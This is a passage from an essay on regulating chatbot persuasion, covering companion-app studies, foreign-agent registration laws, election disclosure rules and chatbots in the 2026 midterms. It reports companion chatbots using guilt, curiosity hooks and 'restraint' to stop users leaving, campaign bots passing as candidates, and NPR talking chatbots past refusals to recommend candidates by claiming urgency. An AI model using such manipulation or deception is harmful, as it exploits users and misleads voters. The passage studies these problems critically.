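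Coercion is a poor fit for chatbot persuasion because a chatbot rarely controls a penalty it could threaten to impose. One with access to a user's email could threaten to publish it, but that would be ordinary blackmail. Corruption is also a poor fit. A bribe typically gets someone to betray a duty to other people, as when an official approves a port lease in return for money, whereas a customer who accepts a discount from a chatbot betrays nobody. An operator could use a chatbot to bribe officials or buy votes, but those acts already have names in existing law.

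Some chatbots can offer or withdraw companionship. Apps such as Replika and Character.ai provide AI friends, partners and confidants. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) notes that users reported reactions resembling grief when Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature. Removing a feature without making a demand is not coercion, but these reactions suggest that a threat to withdraw companionship could put strong pressure on users to meet a demand.

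Suppose a companion chatbot tells a voter that it will end the relationship unless they sign a petition for the port lease. This is a threat if the baseline is the voter's expectation that the relationship will continue. It is more like an offer of further company on new terms if the baseline is the operator's freedom to close the service. The International Court of Justice took a view closer to the second in its *Nicaragua* judgment, which said that a state need not continue trade relations longer than it sees fit unless it has a treaty or other legal obligation to do so. The American embargo was unlawful because it breached a treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. By analogy, a user who had paid for a year would have a better complaint than someone on a free plan.

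The reasoning in *Sebelius* supports the opposite conclusion, since a lonely user may depend on a companion whether or not they have paid. I find this more persuasive, especially where the operator has encouraged the attachment it now exploits. Division 92 would rarely help such a user even if it applied, because its definition of serious harm leaves out ordinary grief and distress.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

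Pressure from companion apps is usually less explicit. De Freitas and colleagues studied what happens when a user says goodbye, which occurred in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations across three sets of chat records.

The researchers first audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then sent a goodbye from a fixed list. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. They then tested five of the tactics in an experiment with 1,161 American adults, who chatted for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie before sending a goodbye. Jessie replied with either a polite farewell or a manipulative message from the audit. Participants could click a prominent button to leave, or stay for up to ten more minutes.

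The table's last two columns compare each tactic with the polite farewell, after which participants sent 0.23 messages on average. The effect is in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely participants' results vary.

| Tactic | What the companion does | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages after the goodbye | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 0.53 |
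| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt it | 21.1% | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| Pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | 19.8% | 1.46 | 0.67 |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something worth staying for | 15.5% | 3.60 | 1.31 |
| Restraint | Talks as if the user needs its permission to leave | 13.4% | 1.59 | 0.61 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

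The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies were manipulative. Including it lowers the average to about 31%.

The most effective message was "before you go, I want to say one more thing". Participants who received it stayed for 98 seconds on average, compared with 16 after the polite farewell. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers found evidence that this message kept people by making them curious, and that all five tactics provoked anger, which made people write more but not stay longer. In 250 conversations that continued, 75.4% of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave. In a further experiment with 1,160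 people, the "one more thing" message worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it does not seem to need a long relationship.

The experiments may overstate these effects. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may not have been in a hurry to go. The polite farewell closed the conversation, whereas "one more thing" invites an answer in any conversation, and replying "what is it?" may just be good manners. Many of the additional messages were people trying to leave again. The experiments measured how long people stayed and how much they wrote, so we can't infer that the same tactics would change a political opinion.

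### Why naming the source does not help

None of the five messages fits either of Milanovic's models of coercion. In the restraint message, the companion pretends to grab the user's arm and says "No, you're not going", but it can't physically hold the user, and the exit button still works. Corn's argument might cover the emotional neglect message if we regard the companion's claim to exist solely for the user as a lie. It would not cover the "one more thing" message if the companion did have something to add. Ohlin's account covers none of the messages, because the participants knew they were talking to an AI companion.

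For the same reason, disclosing the source does little about this kind of pressure. The user can already read the guilt-inducing message, and knowing which company runs the app does not make it easier to ignore. A notice that the app tries to prolong conversations might do more. De Freitas and colleagues did not test one, but in the British experiment, disclosing a chatbot's intent and instructions roughly halved its persuasiveness.

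We can't rely on users' annoyance to solve the problem either. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral reply. The restraint message raised their inclination to quit the app from 46 to 74 on a 100-point scale, but the "one more thing" message did not raise it. Competition might therefore eliminate the crudest tactics but leave the most effective one.

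A rule against this pressure would have to concern the conduct itself, for example by requiring a companion chatbot to accept a user's goodbye. Flourish's results suggest that developers can do this. A rule would be harder to write for the chatbot that keeps returning to a voter's fear of losing a job, because the effect on jobs may be a good reason to support the port lease. Someone would have to decide when repeating the point stops informing the voter and starts wearing them down. Philosophers who understand manipulation as a form of pressure face the same problem.

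## Registering and labelling those who speak for others

Officials who enforce a disclosure law need to find out who is speaking for whom, and whether the speaker has disclosed it. They don't have to decide when an argument turns into pressure. The best-known such law is the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which Congress passed in 1938 out of concern about foreign propaganda.

The rationale, as with Australia's targeted-person offence, is that people can weigh a message better when they know who is behind it. This idea predates FARA. In 1912 Australia's chief justice, Samuel Griffith, upheld a law that made authors sign election articles. He reasoned that many people rely on others in forming their opinions and may give an article more or less weight once they know who wrote it.

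### How FARA works

A person becomes a foreign agent under FARA through a relationship combined with an activity. According to the Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the relationship exists if someone is the representative or employee of a foreign principal, or otherwise acts at its order or request or under its direction or control. Foreign principals include governments and political parties, but also foreign companies and most people outside the United States. The agent must then do at least one of the following within the country:

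- engage in political activities, such as trying to influence officials or the public on American policy or on a foreign government's interests
- work as a publicity agent, public relations adviser, information-service employee or political consultant
- raise or hand out money for the principal
- represent the principal's interests before US officials

This covers a lot of people. Covington's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act (“FARA”)* (2026), a law firm's guide, warns that an agent needs no contract and no fee, and that the principal need not be a government. A foreign official's request for help setting up one meeting in Washington could be enough to make an American an agent. The Justice Department has tried to narrow the word "request" by looking for evidence that the principal gave the agent a task, but there is hardly any case law. In 2019 a federal court in Florida ruled that a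 company had to register as a "publicity agent" because it had agreed to broadcast a foreign state news agency's radio programmes.

An agent has to register within ten days of agreeing to act, and before starting work. The forms describe the principal and the terms of the agreement. Each employee who does substantive work for the principal files a shorter form. Every six months the agent reports again on its activities and the money it has received and spent. The department publishes the filings online.

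Agents must also label "informational materials", meaning anything they distribute for the principal, on paper or electronically. The label names the agent and the principal and refers readers to the Justice Department for more information. A radio broadcast must begin with the label read aloud, and a video must show it long enough to be read. The agent must also send the department a copy of most printed or online material within 48 hours.

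There are eight exemptions from these requirements, including ones for diplomats, ordinary trade, academic and religious work, and lawyers representing a client in legal proceedings. An important one, added in 1995, lets agents of foreign companies register under the less demanding Lobbying Disclosure Act instead, unless a foreign government or political party is the main beneficiary. Anyone who relies on an exemption has the burden of showing that it applies.

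None of these duties restricts what an agent may say. The department states that FARA "does not limit or regulate the content of speech". The penalty of up to five years in prison is for wilfully breaking the disclosure rules. A registered agent who publishes a false story with the correct label has complied with FARA, though the story may still violate defamation law or another statute.

### LibertyWorks and the conference that hid nothing

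Australia's Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme resembles FARA but has a shorter list of principals: foreign governments, foreign political organisations, and entities or individuals tied to a foreign government. It does not include private foreign manufacturers. Political influence must be a main or substantial purpose of the activity, and the agent and the principal must both have expected that the agent might do something of the kind. Anyone who communicates with the public on these terms must register within 14 days and name the principal in the communication itself, for instance at the bottom of each printed page.

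In August 2019, LibertyWorks, an Australian think tank, held a Conservative Political Action Conference in Sydney with the American Conservative Union, a US political organisation that the publicity named as co-host. The Attorney-General's Department asked LibertyWorks to consider whether it had to register under the scheme. LibertyWorks instead went to the High Court, arguing that the duty to register violated the constitution's implied freedom of political communication. It accepted the duty to name the principal in each communication, but argued that registration only added a burden because the audience would already know who the principal was.

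The Human Rights Law Centre's *High Court declares implied freedom of political communication alive and well (mostly)* reports that the High Court of Australia rejected the challenge by five votes to two. In *LibertyWorks Inc v Commonwealth of Australia* (2021), Chief Justice Kiefel and Justices Keane and Gleeson explained why a label is not enough. A speaker at a conference discloses the principal only to those in the room. If they repeat the argument elsewhere, it can enter public debate without its source. A public register preserves the connection and alerts journalists, who have the skill to investigate foreign interests that an ordinary listener would barely understand. The three judges thought the burden modest because the law affects few speakers and bans no message. A foreign government that addresses Australians directly doesn't have to register.

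They were not persuaded by LibertyWorks' openness about its partner, because the scheme's validity depended on its general effect, not on one organisation's circumstances. Much of the paperwork therefore falls to people who are not concealing anything.

Justice Gageler, dissenting, called compulsory registration a prior restraint, because a person has to register before being allowed to speak. He was willing to accept a register limited to information that the public could see, but he objected to a "secret register". The official in charge could demand further information from registrants, publish only some of it, and share the rest with police and security agencies. He and Justice Gordon agreed that information kept from the public could not increase transparency, which was the law's only stated purpose.

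The dissents are persuasive on this point, and they do not weaken the case for public disclosure. The three judges in the majority declined to consider the objection because LibertyWorks had not raised it.

### The British and Canadian registers

Britain opened its Foreign Influence Registration Scheme on 1 July 2025. Its political tier applies to anyone whom a foreign power directs to influence British politics. An enhanced tier, which initially covered Russia and Iran, requires registration of almost any activity, political or not, that those states direct in Britain. Breaching the enhanced tier's rules carries a maximum sentence of five years. Canada's Parliament passed the Foreign Influence Transparency and Accountability Act in June 2024, but the government was still preparing the registry at the end of 2025.

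| Law | Principals | Deadline for registering | Label on public messages | Longest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: FARA | Foreign governments, parties, companies and organisations, and most people abroad | 10 days, and before starting work | Required | 5 years |
| Australia | Foreign governments, political organisations, and those tied to a government | 14 days | Required | 5 years |
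| Britain: political tier | Foreign powers, including governing parties | 28 days | Optional, but can remove the need to register | 2 years |
| Canada | Foreign states and powers, and bodies tied to them | 14 days | Not required | 5 years |

The British rule on labels is close to what LibertyWorks wanted. Someone who publishes a message for a foreign power does not have to register it if the message makes reasonably clear that the foreign power is behind it. This means less paperwork for people who disclose the connection, but it loses the permanent record that the Australian judges considered necessary.

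### Whether a label informs or stigmatises

The US Supreme Court considered the effect of labels in *Meese v Keene* (1987). Barry Keene, a California state senator, wanted to show three films by Canada's National Film Board about nuclear war and acid rain. The Board's New York office was a registered foreign agent. FARA then called such material "political propaganda", a term it defined broadly enough to include accurate and reasonable advocacy. Keene argued that voters would not know the legal definition and would think less of a politician who showed foreign propaganda.

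Keene had evidence for this, including an opinion poll, and the Court accepted that the threat to his reputation gave him the right to sue. But he lost by five votes to three. Justice Stevens, for the majority, reasoned that Congress had used "political propaganda" as a neutral term with its own definition. The law required only additional information, and Keene was still free to show the films and explain the term to his audience. The majority thought that suppressing true information because the public might misunderstand it would be a kind of censorship. Justice Blackmun dissented, arguing that the government had attached an official term of disapproval to the films, and that this discouraged people from showing them.

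Both sides were partly right, because they were talking about different pieces of information. Knowing that the Canadian government's film board made a film helps a viewer judge it. Calling the film "political propaganda" adds little except an insult, however the statute defines the term. The label on the films did not contain the word "propaganda", which came from the statute and from the department's classification of the films. In 1995 Congress replaced the term with "informational materials".

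Changing the term did not remove the stigma entirely. Covington's guide still calls the present label "stigmatizing", although its wording is dry, and the law still calls those who register "foreign agents", which suggests spies to most people. Some loss of trust is unavoidable if the label works. A reader who trusts a lobbyist less after learning who is paying has used the information as intended. It is hard to tell this reasonable loss of trust from reflexive distrust of anything foreign, and a court cannot do so by reading the label.

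### How well the registers work

The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA)* (2026) reports US registrations on behalf of principals in 219 countries, territories and regions between 2001 and 2021. Saudi Arabia and Japan had the most, with 148 each. Public relations made up 59.7% of the entries, lobbying 28.4% and tourism promotion 27.7%, so a fair amount of what people disclose is unlikely to cause concern.

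It is harder to establish who should have registered and didn't. GAO, the US government's auditor, reported in *Improvements Needed in the Administration of Foreign Agent Registration* (1980) that some agents were not registering and others were disclosing too little. Enforcement then remained weak for decades. In the Justice Department speech *Deputy Assistant Attorney General National Security Division Adam Hickey Delivers Remarks*, Hickey counted only seven criminal prosecutions under FARA between 1966 and 2016. By 2014, active registrations had fallen 60% from their peak in the late 1980s. FARA.us' *Origins and Purpose*, a history on a website about the Act, links much of the decline to the 1995 exemption for lobbyists, so the decline doesn't simply show that people were ignoring the law.

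In 2016 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the department had no comprehensive strategy for enforcing FARA. That audit and the discovery of Russian interference in that year's election led the department to enforce the law more actively. Covington's guide reports several dozen criminal charges since then and about 550 current registrants.

Policy changed again in February 2025, when Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors in a memo to bring criminal FARA charges only for conduct resembling "more traditional espionage", and otherwise to rely on civil enforcement and guidance. According to *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026), an annual review by the law firm Saul Ewing, prosecutors began no significant FARA cases in 2025. They also dropped foreign-agent charges against Henry Cuellar, a congressman accused of taking bribes from Azerbaijan, and cited Bondi's memo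 as a reason. President Trump then pardoned Cuellar on the remaining charges.

Some older cases went ahead. A jury convicted the musician Pras Michel in 2023 over a secret lobbying campaign and other crimes, and he received a 14-year sentence in November 2025. Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026) notes that Michel's lawyer told the court nobody would bring such a FARA case today, which the prosecutor denied. FARA.us reports that a Miami jury convicted David Rivera, a former congressman, of FARA offences on 1 May 2026. But the Justice Department has halted its prosecution of a former CIA analyst accused of secretly helping South Korea in return for expensive gifts, according to Law360's *DOJ To Drop Foreign Agent Case Against Ex-CIA Analyst*.

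The department's more recent signals are mixed. In August 2026, under a new attorney general, it said it was considering a final version of new FARA regulations. Covington's *DOJ Signals it will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) expects wider exemptions for companies and law firms and clearer rules for labelling digital media, but there is no publication date. The department has since issued a press release reminding the public of the penalties, which Covington considered unusual enough to suggest stricter enforcement. In November it announced charges against a Russian national over an alleged scheme to gather information on a Silicon Valley company. The Department of Justice's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026) lists charges under a related law that requires agents of foreign governments to notify the attorney general.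 The case fits Bondi's espionage policy well but has little to do with persuasion.

Meanwhile, Texas, Nebraska, Louisiana, Arkansas and Oklahoma passed their own laws in 2025, and similar bills appeared in at least five more states in early 2026 (Langton 2026). Langton sees constitutional problems in how far these laws extend beyond ordinary lobbying rules. Nebraska's law applies only to agents of listed "adversary nations", such as China, Russia and Iran, and of designated terrorist organisations. This departs from Turnbull's principle of judging countries by what they do rather than who they are. The Nebraska Attorney General's Office's *Report on the Administration of the Foreign Adversary and Terrorist Agent Registration* (2026) records no registrations in the first six months. This could mean that no one had anything to register or that those who did failed to register it.

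Australia has had similar trouble. In 2023 Turnbull told a parliamentary committee reviewing his scheme that the register listed nobody in Australia with links to the Chinese Communist Party's main organisation for influence abroad. He said it was certainly untrue that nobody had such links. The committee recommended substantial reforms in 2024.

A register with gaps can still be useful. *The Leniency Lobby* (2026), a report by the anti-corruption group ACDC, examines lobbying in the United States by clients who face accountability abroad. It criticises the rules for not requiring lobbyists to disclose whether a client is under investigation or has a criminal record. The Australian judges hoped a register would make this kind of outside scrutiny possible. But the people most determined to hide are probably the least likely to register, and in their case the law mainly gives prosecutors a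 charge that is easier to prove than bribery or espionage.

### Disclosure laws as political weapons

Robinson (2020), in *"Foreign Agents" in an Interconnected World*, argues that FARA's breadth creates a substantial risk of politicised enforcement, especially against nonprofits, the media and public officials. If a law's wording covers thousands of people and prosecutors pursue only a handful, they may choose their opponents. Even an investigation that leads nowhere costs money and attaches the words "foreign agent" to its target.

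In an early American case, prosecutors in 1951 charged the Peace Information Center, which campaigned for a ban on nuclear weapons, and its chairman, the 82-year-old writer W.E.B. Du Bois, with failing to register. The judge acquitted them because the government had not shown that the group was acting for a foreign principal. In September 2025 a presidential memorandum directed federal agencies to use FARA against groups with foreign ties that the administration associates with political violence or intimidation. Saul Ewing's May 2026 review found no prosecutions resulting from it. But the administration has stopped charging most undisclosed lobbyists while directing investigators towards political groups, which is the kind of discretion that worried Robinson.

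Governments abroad have gone much further, often citing FARA as their model. A 2012 Russian law required organisations that received foreign money and engaged in loosely defined "political activity" to register as foreign agents. Later amendments extended it to journalists and private individuals, who had to put the label on their publications and social media posts. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Ecodefence and Others v Russia* (2022) that the law violated freedom of association. One of its objections was that the law treated foreign funding as if it were foreign control. Hungary passed a law in 2017 that required organisations with foreign donors to register and display that status. The EU's Court of Justice found the law unlawful in 2020, partly because it created a climate of distrust towards those organisations. In 2025 Georgia's ruling party passed what it presented as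 a direct translation of FARA, after an earlier foreign-influence law led to mass protests.

Defenders of disclosure can reply that these are examples of bad drafting. Robinson himself, who considers FARA a poor tool against disinformation, thinks transparency rules are most defensible when they apply to people who clearly act at the direction or control of a foreign government or party and take part in core democratic processes such as lobbying or elections. A law limited in this way would not have covered most of the Russian and Hungarian organisations, whose donors funded them but did not direct them. The Georgian law doesn't refute this reply, because FARA is itself broad and a faithful translation of it would be just as broad.

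Narrower drafting is a good answer to part of Robinson's objection. It reduces the number of people a hostile prosecutor can threaten, and it gives courts a definite question to decide, as in Du Bois's case. But a prosecutor could still choose unfairly among the people the law covers. Publishing regular figures on investigations, including those that led to no charge, would make selective enforcement easier to detect.

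### A register for chatbots

Whether or not FARA itself is extended to AI, lawmakers could borrow its structure for chatbots with domestic sponsors. If a port company paid a chatbot's operator to favour the lease of a port, the operator would have to disclose the arrangement. The same rule would apply if an environmental charity paid for arguments against the lease. The main attraction of a duty triggered by a relationship is that a regulator would examine the contract and the chatbot's standing instructions, and would not have to judge whether the lease is a good idea.

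If a relationship alone triggered the AI rule, it would cover every commercial chatbot. FARA solves a similar problem by also requiring one of a list of activities, and an AI rule could likewise be limited to instructions to favour a position on a political question. FARA's word "request" would also be far too broad, because it would cover a user who asks a chatbot for a letter supporting the lease, and that user doesn't need a warning. A better trigger would be direction by someone other than the user, which is close to Robinson's standard and to the British one.

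*LibertyWorks* gives a reason to require both a label and a public register of sponsors and their instructions. A label in the chat window reaches only the user, just as the speaker's disclosure at a small conference reaches only the audience, and it is lost when the user copies the chatbot's answer into an email or a post. With the register, a journalist could discover that a popular chatbot had been arguing for the lease in a million private conversations, which no single user could notice.

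FARA's duty to file copies would work badly for chatbots. It suits an agent who sends the same leaflet or film to many people, but a chatbot writes something new for each user. Filing every conversation would also expose the users the law is supposed to protect. It would make more sense to file the chatbot's instructions, along with test conversations that contain no personal data. Justice Gageler's objection suggests that the regulator should collect only what it will publish, or the register could become a means of watching political discussion.

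*Meese v Keene* is relevant to how a disclosure label is worded. The label "The port company pays for this chatbot to support the lease" states a fact that the company can confirm or dispute. Labelling the chatbot "This chatbot may be manipulative" would instead judge the content of the conversation, which disclosure was meant to avoid.

Like other forms of disclosure, such a duty would not stop the chatbot from inventing an audit or exploiting the user's fears after the label appears. It also would not apply to a chatbot that favours the lease because of its training data, since there would be no sponsor to name.

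## Election rules on who pays, who speaks and what is synthetic

Much of election law applies to citizens as well as foreigners, so it sometimes covers a domestic port company that pays for political persuasion, which a register of foreign agents does not. Four kinds of election rule might cover a chatbot: disclaimers that name a message's sponsor, bans on foreign spending, labels for AI-generated content, and bans on false statements about voting. Each applies under different conditions, and legislators chose most of those conditions with advertisements in mind.

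### Who paid for the message

In the United States, a federal election disclaimer identifies who paid for a message. According to the Federal Election Commission's *Internet Communication Disclaimers and Definition of "Public Communication"* (2022), a "public communication" generally needs one if a political committee made it, if it expressly advocates the election or defeat of an identified federal candidate, or if it asks for a contribution. Committees must also put disclaimers on emails when they send more than 500 substantially similar copies. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Communications; advertising; disclaimers* also requires disclaimers on committees' websites and internet applications, so a chatbot in a campaign's own app would probably need one.

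Online, the term "public communication" covers only messages "placed for a fee" on another person's website, device, application or advertising platform, according to the definition quoted by State and Federal Communications (2022), a compliance firm. A general assistant that tells a user to vote for someone expressly advocates that candidate's election, but the answer needs no disclaimer because nobody has paid to place it.

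Human influencers benefit from the same gap. Hacking, but Legal's *Paid, Hidden, and Legal*, an essay that proposes a new federal crime of covert sponsorship, reports that in 2023 the commission declined to require disclaimers when campaigns pay influencers to post on their own accounts. In 2024 prosecutors charged two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT with secretly sending nearly $10 million to Tenet Media, a Tennessee company that paid conservative commentators to make videos. The essay argues that no federal law would have required disclosure if an American billionaire had funded Tenet through the same shell companies. In May 2025 the commission lost the quorum it needs to make rules, so it could not then close the gap.

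The EU's rules are broader. *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) covers messages spread by any means if they come from a political actor or are "liable and designed" to influence a vote or legislation. The messages must also be of a kind that people normally pay for, produce in-house or include in an advertising campaign. The European Commission says that the regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025 and that labels must show who paid and how much.

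Most chatbot cases would depend on the word "designed". Under the regulation's preamble, the design should be evident from factors such as a message's sponsor, content and timing, and officials should not infer it only from the message's later impact. An assistant that leans towards one party because of its training data might change votes, but nobody designed it to do so. If an operator deliberately told its own assistant to favour a party, this would probably count as an in-house activity, which the preamble subjects only to the chapter on targeting people with personal data. The labelling duties would therefore apply to a port company that paid for favourable answers from someone else's chatbot, but apparently not to an operator that promoted its own politics.

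Australia requires an "authorisation", a statement of who is responsible for a message, only on matter communicated for the dominant purpose of influencing voters, according to the Australian Electoral Commission's *Authorisation placement, formatting, and language*. Such matter generally needs an authorisation if it is a paid advertisement, is in print, or comes from a "disclosure entity" such as a party or candidate, according to the Commission's *Authorising electoral communications* (2026). A podcaster who is not a disclosure entity needs no authorisation for unpaid political commentary, according to the Commission's *AEC statement* (2025). The same reasoning would exempt an ordinary AI assistant's answer.

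### Keeping foreign money out

Bans on foreign spending differ from Turnbull's line because openness is no defence. In *Bluman v. Federal Election Commission* (Kavanaugh, 2011), two foreigners living in the United States on temporary work visas challenged the federal ban. They wanted to donate to candidates, parties and political groups. One of them, Benjamin Bluman, also wanted to print flyers supporting Barack Obama and hand them out openly in Central Park.

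The court upheld the ban, reasoning that a country may exclude foreign citizens from "activities of democratic self-government" (quoted in Ballot Access News, *U.S. District Court Upholds Ban on Campaign Spending by Non-Permanent Resident Aliens*). This resembles Ohlin's argument that an election belongs to a particular people, but Ohlin would let outsiders take part openly.

The American ban on foreign election spending is strict but narrow. Martin (2026), writing in the *North Carolina Law Review*, notes that foreigners may spend as much as they like on political advocacy that does not explicitly call for a candidate's election or defeat. Under the ban, a foreign company could therefore pay for a chatbot that argues for the port lease, as long as it never tells anyone how to vote in a candidate election. The company's American agents might still have to register under FARA.

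If a foreign developer's general assistant recommends a candidate, the ban on foreign election spending applies only if the developer has spent something on the election. A bias the developer didn't intend looks more like a defect than an expenditure. The case for applying the ban would be much stronger if the developer had paid staff to make the model favour that candidate.

The EU regulation requires disclosure and also excludes some sponsors. In the last three months before a vote, firms may sell political advertising services about that vote only to sponsors who declare that they are EU citizens, permanent residents entitled to vote in it, or EU companies that are not foreign-controlled. At other times, foreign sponsors may advertise if they follow the transparency rules, though member states may be stricter. Australia prohibits anyone without a sufficient connection to the country from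 authorising electoral matter, so a foreign sponsor cannot comply just by giving its name.

### Labelling what a machine made

AI labels disclose how a message was produced but not who paid for it. Australia does not require them. According to the Australian Electoral Commission's *AI & elections*, campaigns may use deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) without disclosing it, but the usual authorisation rules apply. An electoral robocall must begin with an authorisation whether its voice is human or artificial.

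Brazil has gone much further. *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), a set of amendments by the country's highest electoral court, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, requires campaigns to state when they have used AI to create or alter images or sound, and which technology they used. From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, the resolution bans new synthetic content showing a candidate or public figure, even if the content is labelled. If digital manipulation is too difficult for the complainant to prove, a judge may require the other side to prove that the content was lawful.

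In the United States the main rules come from the states. California's law on deceptive AI election content exempted labelled parody, but the label had to be as large as the largest text in the video. Christopher Kohls, whose parody advertisement imitated Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the law in *Kohls v Bonta*. A federal judge blocked most of it in October 2024, partly because the label would have filled the screen, and struck it down in August 2025. He also struck down a companion law on platforms, because federal law shields them from liability for what their users post. The rulings do not make every AI label unconstitutional, and the 2024 ruling left in place a requirement for a spoken notice in audio recordings.

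Labels on pictures and sound would not affect a text conversation, but some states have separate rules for bots. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that campaigns in California and North Dakota must tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant. These laws may not last, because the Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations*, which describes the task force, lists bot disclosure laws among its potential targets.

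### False statements about voting

Democracies are wary of punishing political lies, but false claims about where, when and how to vote are easier to regulate, because a polling date is right or wrong whatever one's politics. The US Supreme Court remarked in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v Mansky* (2018) that a state may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. *Hacking, but Legal* recounts that a federal appeals court struck down Ohio's broader law against false campaign statements, which had an elections commission decide whether contested claims were true.

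Australia's electoral law similarly does not regulate truth in general, but it is an offence to mislead someone in relation to casting a vote. Courts have read this to mean giving misleading information during the election period that could affect how a voter fills in the ballot paper. A chatbot that gives the wrong registration deadline would probably fall outside that reading. An American prosecutor would have a different problem, because a chatbot's mistake is not usually intended to mislead anybody.

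These rules are therefore suited to prosecuting a campaign that instructs its bot to send opponents' supporters to the wrong polling place. They do little about a careless developer whose chatbot gives voters the wrong deadline, even though the harm to those voters is the same. The Australian Electoral Commission has reviewed major chatbots' answers and asked companies to direct users to its website. This may help voters more than a prosecution that has to prove intent.

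### An advertisement, a text conversation and an answer

Suppose a candidate for a national parliament supports leasing the port to a foreign company. Her campaign buys an advertisement on a news site that urges people to vote for her. It also has an AI system make the same recommendation when it texts voters and replies to their questions. Another voter hears nothing from the campaign but asks a general assistant "whom should I vote for?", and the assistant names the candidate. The table shows how some of each jurisdiction's rules would apply if the election were held there.

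| Rule | Advertisement | Campaign's AI text conversation | Assistant's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal disclaimer | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| EU sponsor label | Yes | Yes if the campaign pays an outside firm to run it, probably not if it does so in-house | No |
| Australian authorisation | Yes | Yes, because it comes from a candidate | No |
| Bot disclosure in California and North Dakota | No | Yes | No |
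| Brazil's ban on AI recommendations | No | Unclear, because the ban is addressed to providers of AI systems | Yes |

The American entry for text conversations is doubtful. *FEC Concludes Certain Facebook Ads Require Disclaimers* (2018) recalls that in 2002 the Federal Election Commission exempted text-message advertisements as "small items", a category that includes bumper stickers and pens. The commission was thinking of the space a disclaimer takes up, but a bot that can exchange dozens of messages has room for one. The test for email, more than 500 substantially similar copies, would not work for bots either, because thousands of voters might receive the same opening text but the persuasion comes in replies that differ for each of them.

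Most of these rules are written for messages that someone paid for, that have fixed wording and that the public can see. The regulator knows whom to name because someone paid. Fixed wording lets an official with one copy check what everyone received, and publicity lets a rival or a journalist object. The campaign's text conversation is paid for, but its wording isn't fixed and the public can't see it. The assistant's answer has none of the three features, so none of the sponsor rules in the table cover it.

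If the campaign had secretly paid the assistant's operator, sponsor rules could apply, because the answer would be a message placed for a fee. The EU regulation's preamble mentions sponsored search results and promotion in rankings. But a campaign can also influence an assistant without paying its operator. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by NPR, describes campaigns and influence operations that write online content so that chatbots will repeat it. The original page might carry a proper disclaimer. If the assistant paraphrases the page and omits the disclaimer, the voter reads the argument without learning who sponsored it, perhaps without anyone having broken a rule.

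### Campaign bots in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI text conversations in the November 2026 congressional elections, though nobody seems to know how many did. NPR's July report describes bots that suppliers trained to sound like the candidate. A person usually writes and sends the first text, and the AI system takes over when the voter replies. One supplier, Convos, had worked with ten campaigns the year before and had signed about half of the 100 it wanted for 2026. Another, Vector Political, said it had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, some lasting hours.

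The bots also record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). One user, West Virginia Democratic candidate Ace Parsi, described himself as "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that someone was listening. This is hard to call manipulation if voters know they are talking to a bot and its answers are honest. But if they think the candidate is typing, the campaign is deceiving them about who is listening, even if every policy answer is correct.

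Suppliers told NPR that their clients were reluctant to go public because they wanted to protect their methods and did not know how voters would react. Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, thinks campaigns should immediately disclose that a bot is speaking. He added that a disclaimer "defeats the purpose" of the personal contact texting was meant to provide. This suggests that at least some of the appeal depends on voters believing they are texting with a person. Since 2024, Brazil has banned campaigns from simulating a conversation with a candidate.

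### Errors and recommendations from general assistants

The day before the midterms, NPR published McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. It drew partly on a study of seven chatbots and AI search tools by the Dewey Square Group, a consultancy, for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% of answers contained errors that could keep someone from voting, such as by causing them to miss a deadline or go on the wrong day.

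About a third of Claude's answers on voting were inaccurate or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the researchers had partly used a programming interface in which some safeguards might have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had checked the web version and found similar answers.

Studies of other election questions have produced different error rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the election answers given by four chatbots. MIT researchers told Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, that it was too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias or accuracy. Such errors can do serious harm even when no one is trying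 to influence the voter, which matters for a criterion of manipulation.

NPR also asked five chatbots for recommendations in New York state races, posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter. All five declined at first. NPR overcame most of the refusals by saying that the user was in a hurry. Within two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini had given candidate lists to both the liberal and the conservative, but none gave one to the independent. The Dewey Square researchers call such answers "leaky refusals".

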